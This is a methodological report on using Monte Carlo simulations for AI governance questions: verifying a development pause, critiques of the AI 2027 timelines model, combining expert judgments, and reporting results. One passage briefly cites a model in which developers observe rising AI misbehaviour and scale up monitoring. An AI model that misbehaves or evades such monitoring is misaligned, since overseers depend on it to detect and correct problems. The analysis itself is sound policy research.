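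In his study of a single laboratory, Gan treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. The regulator promises to keep monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months. Without protection, the final AI system would exceed the ceiling about 57-fold, so safety research has to halve the risk 5.8 times. At the central estimate of productivity, that takes at least 17.2 months even if all compute goes to safety, and the deadline allows 30 months in total. No policy can keep both promises if productivity is below 17.2/30, or 57 percent, of the estimate.

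Gan asks for a guarantee that holds at every level of productivity the regulator can't rule out. A Monte Carlo analyst would instead draw productivity from a probability distribution. With an invented log-normal distribution whose 90 percent range runs from a third to three times the central estimate, productivity is too low for any policy to keep both promises in 20 percent of draws, so no policy can have a success rate above 80 percent. A single run at the central estimate might still show both promises kept.

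### Rivals and companies that react

Policies change what other people do. A country that expects faster inspections may hurry. If it shortens its catch-up time by 15 percent, the success rate in the response-window example falls from 84 to 78 percent. Or the country may decide not to cheat. Suppose better inspections lower the chance of a violation from 50 to 30 percent. The chance of a violation that succeeds then falls from 14 to 5 percent, and more than half of that reduction comes from deterrence, either alone or combined with faster response. A model that starts with a violation leaves out the benefit of deterrence.

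The follower in Gan's comparison of domestic policies does its research on a fixed schedule, and only its gains from copying depend on what the leader does. The rise from 80 to 97 percent under the risk ceiling was therefore calculated on the assumption that the follower never slows down in return. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets each country choose whether to pause. A country pauses if the catastrophe it fears is severe enough compared with what it could win, and the severity required depends on the capability gap between the countries. Depending on these values, both countries pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the follower races. A domestic rule that narrows the gap could change the outcome.

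An analyst can include such reactions by drawing the rival's beliefs and aims, using the same draw for every policy, and letting the rival choose its action under each policy. Gan's agreement game works this way for a single set of payoffs. The rule for the rival's choice will also be uncertain, but it is often more plausible than the assumption that the rival follows a fixed schedule.

Companies also react, but EleutherAI assumes that developers keep devoting the same share of their effort to safety even if they observe more and more misbehaviour. Among the draws where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI contributes as much labour as people, 60 percent end below the line, compared with 29 percent of those where it is higher. This suggests that a policy of tripling monitoring only after observed misbehaviour rises might achieve much of the benefit at a lower cost, provided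 the change came soon enough.

### When a ranking is more reliable than the rates

Errors in a model often affect every policy in the same direction, so a ranking can be right even if all the success rates are wrong. The table repeats the comparison for better inspections under assumptions from earlier in the report.

| Assumption | Without the policy | With the policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original distributions | 72% | 84% | 12 points |
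| Ranges twice as wide on the log scale | 61% | 69% | 8 points |
| Medians of C and D swapped | 28% | 43% | 15 points |
| Expert who puts D at 2 to 8 months | 97% | 99% | 2 points |
| Expert who puts D at 10 to 40 months | 20% | 35% | 16 points |

The policy is better in every row, and would be under any distributions, because shortening D never turns a success into a failure. But the gain ranges from 2 to 16 points, so the ranking alone isn't enough to decide whether the inspections are worth their cost.

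Policy rankings are less reliable when the policies help in different situations. For example, a whistleblower programme might halve the share of violations that inspectors never find, without speeding up detection of the others.

| Violations never found | No policy | Faster inspections | Whistleblower programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 76% | 68% |
| 25% | 54% | 63% | 63% |
| 40% | 43% | 50% | 58% |

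The ranking of policies changes when inspectors miss about 25 percent of violations. A threshold like this is easier to discuss than a full distribution. If nobody thinks inspectors could miss more than 15 percent, the ranking stays the same, even though the success rates depend on the exact figure.

An analyst can test a ranking by checking whether it changes under each expert's distributions, other ranges and correlations, or other definitions of success, using the same random draws for every policy in each rerun. The analyst can also check whether the ranking depends on a part of the model that nobody has good evidence for, such as Gan's rule for when the danger ends.

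Agreement between independently built models is stronger evidence. Shea and colleagues compared 17 Covid models whose estimates of infections under an immediate reopening varied widely, but in every model that policy led to the most infections. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* cites a similar result for Ebola, where projections of the epidemic's size differed greatly but estimates of how the control strategies compared were much closer.

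Rankings of AI policies probably deserve less trust than rankings of epidemic policies. Epidemiologists broadly agree that fewer contacts mean fewer infections, so their models differ mostly in the size of the effect they predict. With AI, the direction of a policy's effect is often in dispute. Slower development gives safety researchers more time, but it also gives rivals a chance to catch up. If a model includes only one of these effects, running more draws will not change its ranking.

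## When the model itself may be wrong

The response-window example gives a success rate of 72 percent, and a million more draws would not change it. Every draw takes the catch-up time C from a distribution with a median of 12 months, Gan's figure for a follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause. The example leaves out the date of the violation, which matters a great deal in Gan's model because compute grows while both countries comply. A follower that waits until month 24 needs only 5.74 months to catch up.

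If the median of C is 5.74 months and everything else stays the same, the success rate falls 40 points, to 32 percent. This drop is larger than the effect of any correlation between C and D, and more than three times the effect of doubling the width of both ranges. A sensitivity analysis would not have revealed the drop, because such an analysis can only rank parameters already in the model.

Once the analyst notices the omission, they can treat the violation's start date as a parameter like any other. If the violation is equally likely to start at any point in the first 24 months, the success rate is about 53 percent. But a follower that understands how its position improves over time would wait, which brings the rate back towards 32 percent. Whether to model the date as random or strategic is another decision about the model's form.

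### Adding time to Carlsmith's chain

Bates raised the same problem in a second essay, also entered in an AI risk contest. Forecasters had many methods for estimating parameters, from surveys to comparisons with the brain, but they rarely questioned structures such as Carlsmith's chain of steps. The chain gives the probability of a catastrophe but not its timing, so it can't represent anything that might happen before the catastrophe.

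Bates turned the chain into a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from AI that nobody can control, a solution to alignment that permanently removes this risk, and some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. Each of the thousands of simulation runs drew the length of each stage from survey answers and recorded which outcome came first. Bates held the probability of each step at its survey average so only the new structure could change the result. The risk of an uncontrolled AI catastrophe fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

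The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a single run at the medians, the solution would therefore come a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents put the solution first, and the simulated race includes their answers too. Some of the fall in risk is not reassuring, because part of the probability moved to other catastrophes. The new structure, unlike the old one, can also be used to estimate the effect of a delay. Inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk.

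Bates did not claim to have a better model than Carlsmith's. The race treats alignment as a single discovery and assumes that the discovery takes time, when it might depend more on money or expertise. Carlsmith's chain avoids these mistakes only because it does not model how alignment is discovered. In an exploratory version of the race, people could also avoid catastrophe by inventing a reliable test for unsafe AI before they gave it power, and the risk fell further. The 6.7 percent is probably best read as a second estimate, and another plausible change to the model's structure could move it just as far.

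### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying simulation forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers about 30 times as fast. In the simpler of the simulation's two versions, METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, grows until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. The modellers used a success rate of 80 percent instead of METR's usual 50 percent.

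| Input | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes in every draw |
| First doubling time | median 4.5 months, 80 percent range 2.5 to 9 months |
| Shape of growth | exponential in about 40 percent of draws, superexponential in 40 to 45 percent |
| Shortening of each successive doubling, if superexponential | 10 percent in every draw |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | median 1.5 months for one forecaster, 10 years for another |
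| Speed-up of research by AI | median 1.1-fold at the start, then rising |

"Superexponential" only means faster than exponential, and many curves fit that description. The modellers chose one in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, n doublings take:

time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon after t months:

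horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The formula gives an infinite horizon at 45 months and no meaningful value after that. The table shows how this affects the forecast, before accounting for any speed-up from AI research. It assumes a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Growth required | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
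| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | just under 45 months |

The two forecasters' requirements differ 80-fold, but under superexponential growth this shifts the arrival date by only eight months. The starting value also has little effect, so the forecast depends very little on the data it extrapolates from. When a Reddit user replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds in the actual simulation, the most common arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

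A computational physicist writing under a pseudonym made these points in a long critique in June 2025. The physicist argued that the modellers' reasons for expecting faster growth did not support this particular curve, but did not rule out superexponential growth. One reason was that going from week-long to year-long tasks might take fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones. The physicist doubted this because AI learns from examples, and the internet has far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Another reason was that companies now release their systems sooner after training. But if older systems waited longer for release, their abilities existed earlier than the chart shows, so the true trend is slower. The modellers withdrew that argument.

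The modellers preferred the second version. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering, and then adds estimated delays for skills that the test doesn't cover. In their report, they fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which gave a date between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used the forecasters' own ranges, one of which ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The modellers replied that they had adjusted the fitted dates for other considerations and should have said so more clearly.

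The modellers also had to guess the highest score that AI could ever reach. When the physicist estimated this ceiling from the data, the curve levelled off near the scores AI already had. The modellers rejected that estimate because reference solutions score twice as high, and they seem right to have done so. Still, this means that their judgment about the ceiling largely determines a curve that looks like a statistical fit.

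The modellers paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes, and agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent typical runs of the simulation. On the main dispute, they accepted that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but thought the physicist's slower alternative less plausible. They also said that nobody could yet test every part of such a model against data without leaving out important factors. Even assuming no superexponential growth in the horizon itself, they put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10 percent. They first replied that the critique would not change their median much, but later added that it might.

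### Five years later in the next model

In December 2025 the group replaced the simulation with the AI Futures Model, which tracks computing power, research staff and software progress and calculates the time horizon from them. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor had. With one forecaster's median inputs and superexponential growth in both models, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The modellers broke the delay down roughly as follows:

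| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it automates coding fully | 2 years |
| Experiments need computing power, not just researchers | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

The first two rows, which account for three of the five years, come mainly from the equations. In the old model, each gain in software efficiency was as easy as the last, so doubling the research effort permanently doubled the rate of progress. The modellers hadn't realised they were assuming this. They had also overestimated how much AI would help before it could automate all coding, and a programming error accounted for about half of that overestimate.

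The old ensemble's arrival dates ranged widely, but the range reflected only the uncertainty that its equations allowed. The new model gives a 9 percent probability of arrival before the old median date, compared with 50 percent in the old ensemble. The trend after full automation of AI research also changed direction. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution took about 30 percent less time than the one before. In the new one, if only the quality of research decisions improves, each doubling takes 20 percent longer at the median, although 38 percent of draws still show acceleration.

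New data then moved the dates the other way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, after METR revised its tests and measured newer systems. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The cut in the required horizon seems harder to defend than the shorter doubling times, since one impressive system is little evidence of how a test score translates into a programmer's whole job.

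### Running the model on the past

An analyst can find problems of this kind without waiting for a successor, most easily by running the model on years that have already happened. The physicist did this with the old model's formula for AI's effect on research, which gave a research speed of about 0.6 for 2022 and 1.1 for 2025. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster between 2022 and 2024. The modellers had chosen the 1.1 to match that estimate but hadn't looked at the value the formula implied for 2022. For the speed to be 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the superhuman coder would have to speed up research by only 17 percent.

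Passing the test is weaker evidence about a model than failing it, because very different curves can fit the same data. The physicist fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The modellers' superexponential curve and a gentler acceleration fitted about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. If allowed to ignore a few awkward points, the physicist could draw six defensible curves, which put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never.

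A stricter test is to fit the model to data up to some date and compare its forecast with what happened next. Eleven data points are too few to hold many back, so the modellers have to make forecasts and wait. Kokotajlo has compared the AI 2027 scenario with events in this way, and estimates that events have moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

Models of misuse are harder to test. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that estimates of the damage from past incidents vary widely between sources, so the modeller may have no agreed figure to match. Records of cyberattacks rarely show whether the attackers used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, data on attacks without it will become scarce, and experiments with volunteers may be the only way to measure AI's effect.

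### Discarding and reweighting draws

Analysts can also use observations to discard or reweight individual draws. Davidson, for example, discarded draws that implied implausibly high automation in 2023. Reweighting keeps every draw but counts each one in proportion to how probable the observation is under that draw.

Suppose three equally likely draws have the time horizon doubling every 3, 4.5 and 6 months, so they predict 4, 2.7 and 2 doublings in a year. The measured value is then 3 doublings, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is half a doubling. The middle draw gets 75 percent of the weight after this measurement, and the others about 13 percent each.

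If the measurement had found 7 doublings, practically all the weight would go to the fastest draw. The reweighted ensemble would show very little uncertainty, even though that draw predicted a 16-fold increase and the measured increase was 128-fold. Weights only compare the draws with each other, so the analyst should also check whether any draw fits the observation reasonably well. If none does, the analyst should treat that as evidence against the model's form.

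### Rival models and how to weight them

Building a second model is usually more informative than continuing to check the first, especially if different people build it. Jackson and colleagues list fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and several other structures for such models, and find no consensus on which suits which AI risk. In a Bayesian network, each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. This makes it easy to show how defences affect an attack, but a standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent AI speeding up the research that improves AI.

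Rival models are hard to compare unless the modellers agree on the outcome, the end date and any inputs they share. More detail isn't always an advantage. A model with 5 parameters has 10 pairwise correlations and one with 10 has 45, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current models set them all to zero without justification. The physicist counted about nine parameters in the simpler version of the AI 2027 model and about 14 in the other, compared with METR's 11 data points. The modellers preferred to include a best guess for every factor they thought relevant. Leaving a factor out does amount to guessing that it has no effect, but every added factor also gives them another way to reach the date they already expected.

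When two models pass the checks, the analyst can report their results separately or average them. In the response-window example, the model with a fixed catch-up time gives 72 percent, the model with a late violation gives 32 percent, and their equally weighted average is 52 percent. As with experts who disagree, the separate figures are more useful to a negotiator, because they show that a shorter pause or a limit on new computing power could help more than better inspectors.

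The weights can be based on how well each model predicted past data. METR's data, however, would leave the weights of the two fitted curves unchanged. The AI 2027 simulation already gave weights to different models, since it drew the shape of growth along with the parameters. But it drew from too few shapes, all based on the assumption that research gets no harder.

Some analysts would also put a weight on "none of these models". Suppose the fixed catch-up time gets 50 percent, the late violation 30 percent and neither of them 20 percent. The first two contribute 0.5 × 72 + 0.3 × 32, or about 46 percentage points, to the success rate. The remaining 20 percent has no equations and therefore no success rate of its own, so the analyst has to decide what to do with it:

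- Ignoring it and rescaling the other weights gives 57 percent, but this assumes that the unknown model would agree with the average of the known ones.
- Giving it a success rate from outside the models, such as the record of other arms-control agreements, keeps a single number. With an outside rate of 50 percent, the result is 56.
- Leaving it open gives a range of 46 to 66 percent, from certain failure to certain success in the unknown case.

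The range seems the most honest choice when the analyst has no outside rate. People forecasting dates tend to make the adjustment by feel. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from his model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown errors and for a shortage of training data that the model leaves out. He did this partly because he had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model, from December 2028 to 2030, and the new model suggested that he had been right to. One success is only weak evidence for how large the next adjustment should be.

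### Bounds instead of a distribution

Sometimes an expert can't give a distribution for a parameter without inventing most of it. An expert on inspections might say only that the median of D lies between 6 and 10 months. Running the response-window example at both ends gives success rates of 84 and 60 percent. The analyst doesn't average the two rates, because the expert doesn't know whether any value in between is more likely than another.

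Bounds widen quickly as more inputs become uncertain in this way. If the median of C could also be anywhere from 5.74 to 12 months, the success rate lies between 21 and 84 percent. That range may fairly describe what anyone knows, but it won't help a government that would sign at 70 percent and refuse at 60. Bounds are most useful when the whole range falls on one side of the decision threshold.

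*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) applies a related idea to expert opinion. It describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. A stated probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, so it doesn't show the ignorance. An expert who says 25 percent could mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which makes a catastrophe 25 percent plausible, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which makes it 99.7 percent plausible with almost no evidence either way.

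This can change what a disagreement is about. Lohn takes two groups of forecasters from an earlier study. One group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1 percent, and the other put it at 25 percent. Both could have had a belief of 0.05 percent, in which case the sceptics had strong evidence against extinction and the worried group had hardly any. He thinks their beliefs probably did differ, based on the reasons they gave, but nobody asked the questions that would have settled it.

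Combining experts is where the method runs into difficulty. In his example, one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and the other 20 percent. The result depends on what they think about the rest, and on the rule for handling contradictions:

| Meaning of the remaining 85 and 80 percent | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
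| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30 percent reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30 percent reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

In the first row, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, so belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent. In the next two rows, the experts agree that there will be a catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree that there won't be one with a weight of 0.68, and contradict each other with the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule drops the contradictions and rescales the rest, which gives a belief of 0.03/0.71. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same papers, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging instead, which gives the two unreliable experts a joint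 belief of 5.2 percent.

He acknowledges that the rules can give strange and conflicting results. The same two opening statements can produce a belief anywhere from 3 to 32 percent, which is a good reason to ask experts for more than one number. He suggests that policymakers ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The combined figures are less useful for deciding what to do. A government that learns that a catastrophe has a belief of 3 percent and a plausibility of 32 percent still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and neither number gives the expected loss.

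### Policies that work under several models

Robust decision making avoids the problem of choosing weights. The analyst runs every policy under many combinations of models and parameters, without saying how probable each combination is, and looks for a policy that does acceptably well in nearly all of them. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, sets out the method.

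A common measure is regret, the gap between a policy's result in one case and the best result any of the policies achieves in that case. The table compares two policies in the response-window example. Better inspections shorten D by a quarter. A compute cap stops both countries from adding chips and data centres during the pause, so the median of C stays at 12 months no matter when the violation starts.

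| Policy | Success, violation on day one | Success, violation in month 24 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72% | 32% | 40 points |
| Better inspections | 84% | 47% | 25 points |
| Compute cap | 72% | 72% | 12 points |

The cap has the smallest maximum regret. An analyst with probabilities might instead choose inspections, which have the higher average success rate if the chance of an early violation is above about two thirds. Presenting the disagreement this way is useful to a government, which may have a view on whether its rival would violate early even if it has no view on the spread of a log-normal distribution.

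The second part of the method is to search for the conditions under which a policy fails. Suppose failure means a success rate below one half. With better inspections, the median of D is 6 months, so the policy fails once the median catch-up time drops below 6 months, around month 23 of the pause. Negotiators who prefer inspections could therefore limit the pause to less than two years, or schedule a review before then. In a model with dozens of parameters, a computer searches for simple combinations of values under which most of the failures occur.

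The method still depends on which cases the analyst includes. A single far-fetched case can determine the largest regret, and the calculation leaves out any case that nobody thought of. For example, if the follower could hide new data centres from the inspectors, the cap would do much worse than it does in the table.

### Harms that nobody has listed

Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this isn't possible for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for extending the list of ways AI might fail. They divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined, and try to move events from the third group to the second.

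One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. The teams then repeat the process with new stories. This approach is based on a request from the US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Nothing like it had ever happened, but the request gave the amount of explosive and the wind speed, so an insurer could work out which of its customers' buildings would be contaminated.

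A simple formula gives the benefit of speculating about possible events. If an imagined kind of event happens λ times a year and costs ξ on average, its expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. An analyst who doesn't speculate still notices the risk with some probability π, and so underestimates the loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. For example, a hypothetical event that happens once in 50 years and costs $100 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year, and an analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of it would miss $1.5 billion of that on average. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the error is in the estimate of how often catastrophes happen, not necessarily how bad they are. Speculation helps less if ordinary analysts get better at imagining such events without help.

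The formula depends on the underwriters' estimates being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues add random errors to the estimated losses, but these errors cancel out, whereas people who read a vivid story may consistently overestimate its probability. Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart may help with this. The underwriters also have to generalize from one story to a category. A bomb at one street corner on one morning has a negligible probability, so they must estimate the frequency of all sufficiently similar events, and the story doesn't define which events are similar enough. The paper also acknowledges in a footnote that analysts who have speculated a lot may become overconfident and underestimate whatever they still haven't imagined.

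For a simulation, the stories are probably more useful than the loss estimates. Someone asked to describe how the pause agreement collapses might write about a false alarm, in which inspectors report a violation that never happened and the other country restarts its research. The response-window example leaves out this outcome because it begins with a real violation. In a model with false alarms, faster inspections could turn some successes into failures.

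### False precision and unstated judgments

Besides criticizing the AI 2027 model's equations, the physicist objected that readers who see thousands of draws and a smooth curve may think the date comes from data, and people were making life decisions based on it. In the discussion, one commenter argued that if forecasters choose the curve and then set its most sensitive parameters by intuition, they might as well draw the graph by hand. The physicist declined to offer another date and recommended plans that work even if forecasts are badly wrong.

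The modellers answered that people who reject the model still have to act on some view of when powerful AI will arrive, and that unwritten intuitions are harder to criticise. The episode supports them, since the physicist could find the infinite horizon and the implausible speed for 2022 only because the group had published its code and inputs. Both main forecasters also changed their dates partly because of their modelling, so the model did more than illustrate opinions they already held. Jackson and colleagues similarly see value in building a risk model before anyone puts numbers in it, because the work exposes assumptions and missing evidence.

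These are good arguments for building and publishing models, but they are weaker as a defence of the headline date, because readers trust a precise curve more than a hunch even when both rest on the same judgment. The remedy is to publish results from different model structures as prominently as the percentiles from any single structure. Readers would have had a much better idea of how seriously to take 2027 if they had known that a reasonable change to the equations could move the forecast date for the superhuman coder by three years.

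Regulators will soon need an answer to this problem. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what those are. Without agreement, a developer could try several model structures and submit the one that gives the lowest risk estimate. A regulator could make this harder by requiring results from at least two structures and letting someone other than the developer choose the second.

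## Reporting the results to decision-makers

Officials rarely have time to study a simulation, and many will remember only one number from it. A good report makes clear what that number refers to and how much it would change under other reasonable assumptions.

### What a report must contain

Eight items cover most of what a reader needs. The table fills them in for the response-window example, with an ensemble of 2,000 draws.

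| Item | Response-window example |
|---|---|
| Outcome and date | The other country detects a violation and responds before the cheater catches up. The violation starts on the first day of the pause, which has no end date. |
| Success rate and its conditions | 72 percent, given that a violation happens and inspectors eventually find it |
| Draws and sampling error | 2,000 draws, about 1 percentage point |
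| Source of each distribution | The median of C comes from Gan, who relies on a forecasting group's judgment. The range of C and everything about D are invented. |
| Correlations | None assumed. The rate is 68 percent at a correlation of −0.6 and 81 percent at +0.6. |
| Parameters that matter most | D, with a first-order Sobol index of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for C |
| Other model forms | 32 percent if the violation starts in month 24 and compute keeps growing until then |
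| Code | The program, its inputs and the random seed, which lets others repeat the same draws |

The 72 percent applies only to cases in which the other country cheats. Without the first two rows, a reader could mistake it for the chance that the treaty works.

The sampling error belongs in the methods section rather than beside the headline rate, because changing the correlation or the date of the violation changes the rate much more. With the payoffs used earlier, signing is worthwhile only if the rate is above two thirds, so officials need to discuss the date, which can move the rate across that threshold, but not the correlation.

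For many AI parameters, an honest entry in the sources row would be "the author's guess". This is awkward to publish, but it shows readers which inputs to challenge first. The code also helps readers scrutinize the model, because a written description always leaves out some of what a program does.

A summary for ministers could be short: "If the other country cheats from the first day, we respond in time in about 72 of 100 simulated cases. If it waits two years before cheating, while its computing power grows, we respond in time in about 32. Most of the inputs are assumptions, not measurements."

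### Choosing a display

| Display | What it shows | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | The number of draws in each range of a result | The shape depends on the axis and the width of the bars |
| Fan chart | Percentiles of a quantity at each date, as nested bands | Readers take the central line for a course of events |
| Exceedance curve | The share of draws above each level | Readers new to it may take it for a trend over time |
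| Table of success rates | Results under several policies or assumptions | Every row looks equally plausible |
| Counts out of 100 | A single rate, such as 28 failures in 100 draws | The draws sound like real events |

Histograms are familiar, but the tallest bar is a poor guide to the best estimate because its position depends on the axis. If each bar covers the same number of months, a histogram of D peaks at about 6 months. On a log axis, where the ratio of upper to lower limit is the same for every bar, it peaks at 8 months. Draws in which inspectors never find the violation don't fit on either axis and need a separate bar.

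An exceedance curve helps when the size of a failure matters. A curve for the ratio of response time (D) to catch-up time (C) shows that the response takes longer than the catch-up in 28 percent of draws, at least 1.5 times as long in 12 percent, and at least twice as long in 6 percent. Insurers use exceedance curves for yearly losses, and the curves would also suit the cyber-misuse models.

Counts out of 100 work well for comparing two policies, provided the denominator stays the same. Better inspections cut failures from 28 in 100 to 16 in 100, and readers can compare those figures more easily than "1 in 4" and "1 in 6". Writing "100 simulated cases" makes readers less likely to imagine 100 past treaties. A risk of 0.1 percent is better written as 10 in 10,000 than as a tenth of a case in 100.

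For the response-window example, a short table of success rates would probably be most useful to negotiators, who need to know which assumptions could change their decision. A fan chart would add nothing because the example has no yearly output. Models of AI progress do produce yearly output, but fan charts of it are easy to misread.

### Why the median line may match no trajectory

The analyst plots the central line of a fan chart by finding the median across all the draws for each year, then joining the medians. The median usually comes from a different draw each year.

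Suppose every trajectory contains exactly one AI accident, which costs $9 billion and is equally likely to happen in 2027, 2028 or 2029. In any one year, two thirds of the trajectories have no loss, so the median loss is zero. A line through the yearly medians shows no loss in any year, and a line through the yearly averages shows a loss of $3 billion every year, but no trajectory follows either line. The yearly medians also add up to zero, although the median total loss over the three years is $9 billion.

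A 90 percent band contains 90 percent of the draws in each year, but it may contain fewer than 90 percent of whole trajectories. If a quantity varied independently from year to year, only 35 percent of trajectories would stay inside the band for ten years.

Scenario writers face the same difficulty. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland imagined a 3 percent chance each month of something extraordinary happening. A writer who always picks the most likely development will leave such an event out every month, even though the chance of at least one in three years is 67 percent. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably should have included more surprises, but each one would have given critics an improbable event to point to.

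The simplest remedy is to plot a dozen randomly chosen trajectories over the bands. If the report needs one story to illustrate the results, the analyst can pick a draw whose outcome is close to the median and label it as a single draw.

### When the author says a share is not a probability

Tadepalli found a software intelligence explosion (SIE) in 49 percent of draws and added, "This share is not the probability of an SIE." He chose the input distributions to span the published evidence rather than to express how likely he thinks each value is. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development, while the question is about the future.

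The model's scope is another reason for caution. Tadepalli models the computing power that runs automated researchers but leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments. A shortage of computing power for either could prevent an explosion, so the 49 percent figure depends on the assumption that neither will be the bottleneck.

Tadepalli gives readers most of the items in the checklist, including the number of draws, a table of distributions, the independence assumption, the Sobol indices and the code. He also lists other researchers' estimates of the returns to software research, with central values from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models. Used as the efficiency ratio in his model, the lower value would rule out an explosion but the higher one would not. The weak point is the abstract, which is all that many people will read. There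 he gives the 49 percent and calls an explosion "plausible but uncertain" without including the warning.

The efficiency ratio is smaller than the capability ratio in 80 percent of draws, so Tadepalli considers it a more robust result that efficiency, not capability, is the likely bottleneck. There is good reason to agree, because research input growth cancels out of the comparison and it doesn't matter whether either ratio is just above or just below one. The comparison still depends on the other five inputs.

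An official deciding whether a precaution is worth taking needs a probability, however, and the modeller doesn't offer "49 percent of draws" as one. One solution is to publish the modeller's personal forecast next to the model's output, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does. With Lifland's inputs, superintelligence follows full automation of coding within three years in 43 percent of draws. His own probability is 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. He also moved the 90th percentile for the automation of coding from 2062 to 2085. He reports the model's results and his adjustments separately, so readers can accept one and reject the other.

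### Two estimates of smuggled AI chips

The United States bans exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the ban. Nobody has a record of how many chips they move, so two organisations have used Monte Carlo simulations to estimate the number.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, first estimated AI chip smuggling to China before there was much evidence. According to its report *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a concerted effort could bring in anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, but the researchers' best guess for actual smuggling in 2023 was only in the hundreds. They told readers to take the results mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible".

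By 2025 journalists had documented single orders of more than 2,000 AI chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The simulation covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud-computing company as a front, buy chips in bulk and send some of them to China.

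CNAS made clear that its estimate of smuggled chips extrapolates from reported cases rather than counting confirmed ones, and it published the code. But its summary doesn't give the percentage of draws that fall between 10,000 and "several hundred thousand" chips. It also describes the result inconsistently, saying in one place that smugglers more likely than not moved over 100,000 chips and in another that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000. A log-normal distribution fitted to the published interval gives only a 55 to 60 percent probability of exceeding 100,000, which supports the first wording better. The stronger wording is also based on news reports and online listings, but a reader could easily think that the simulation had shown the figure to be nearly certain.

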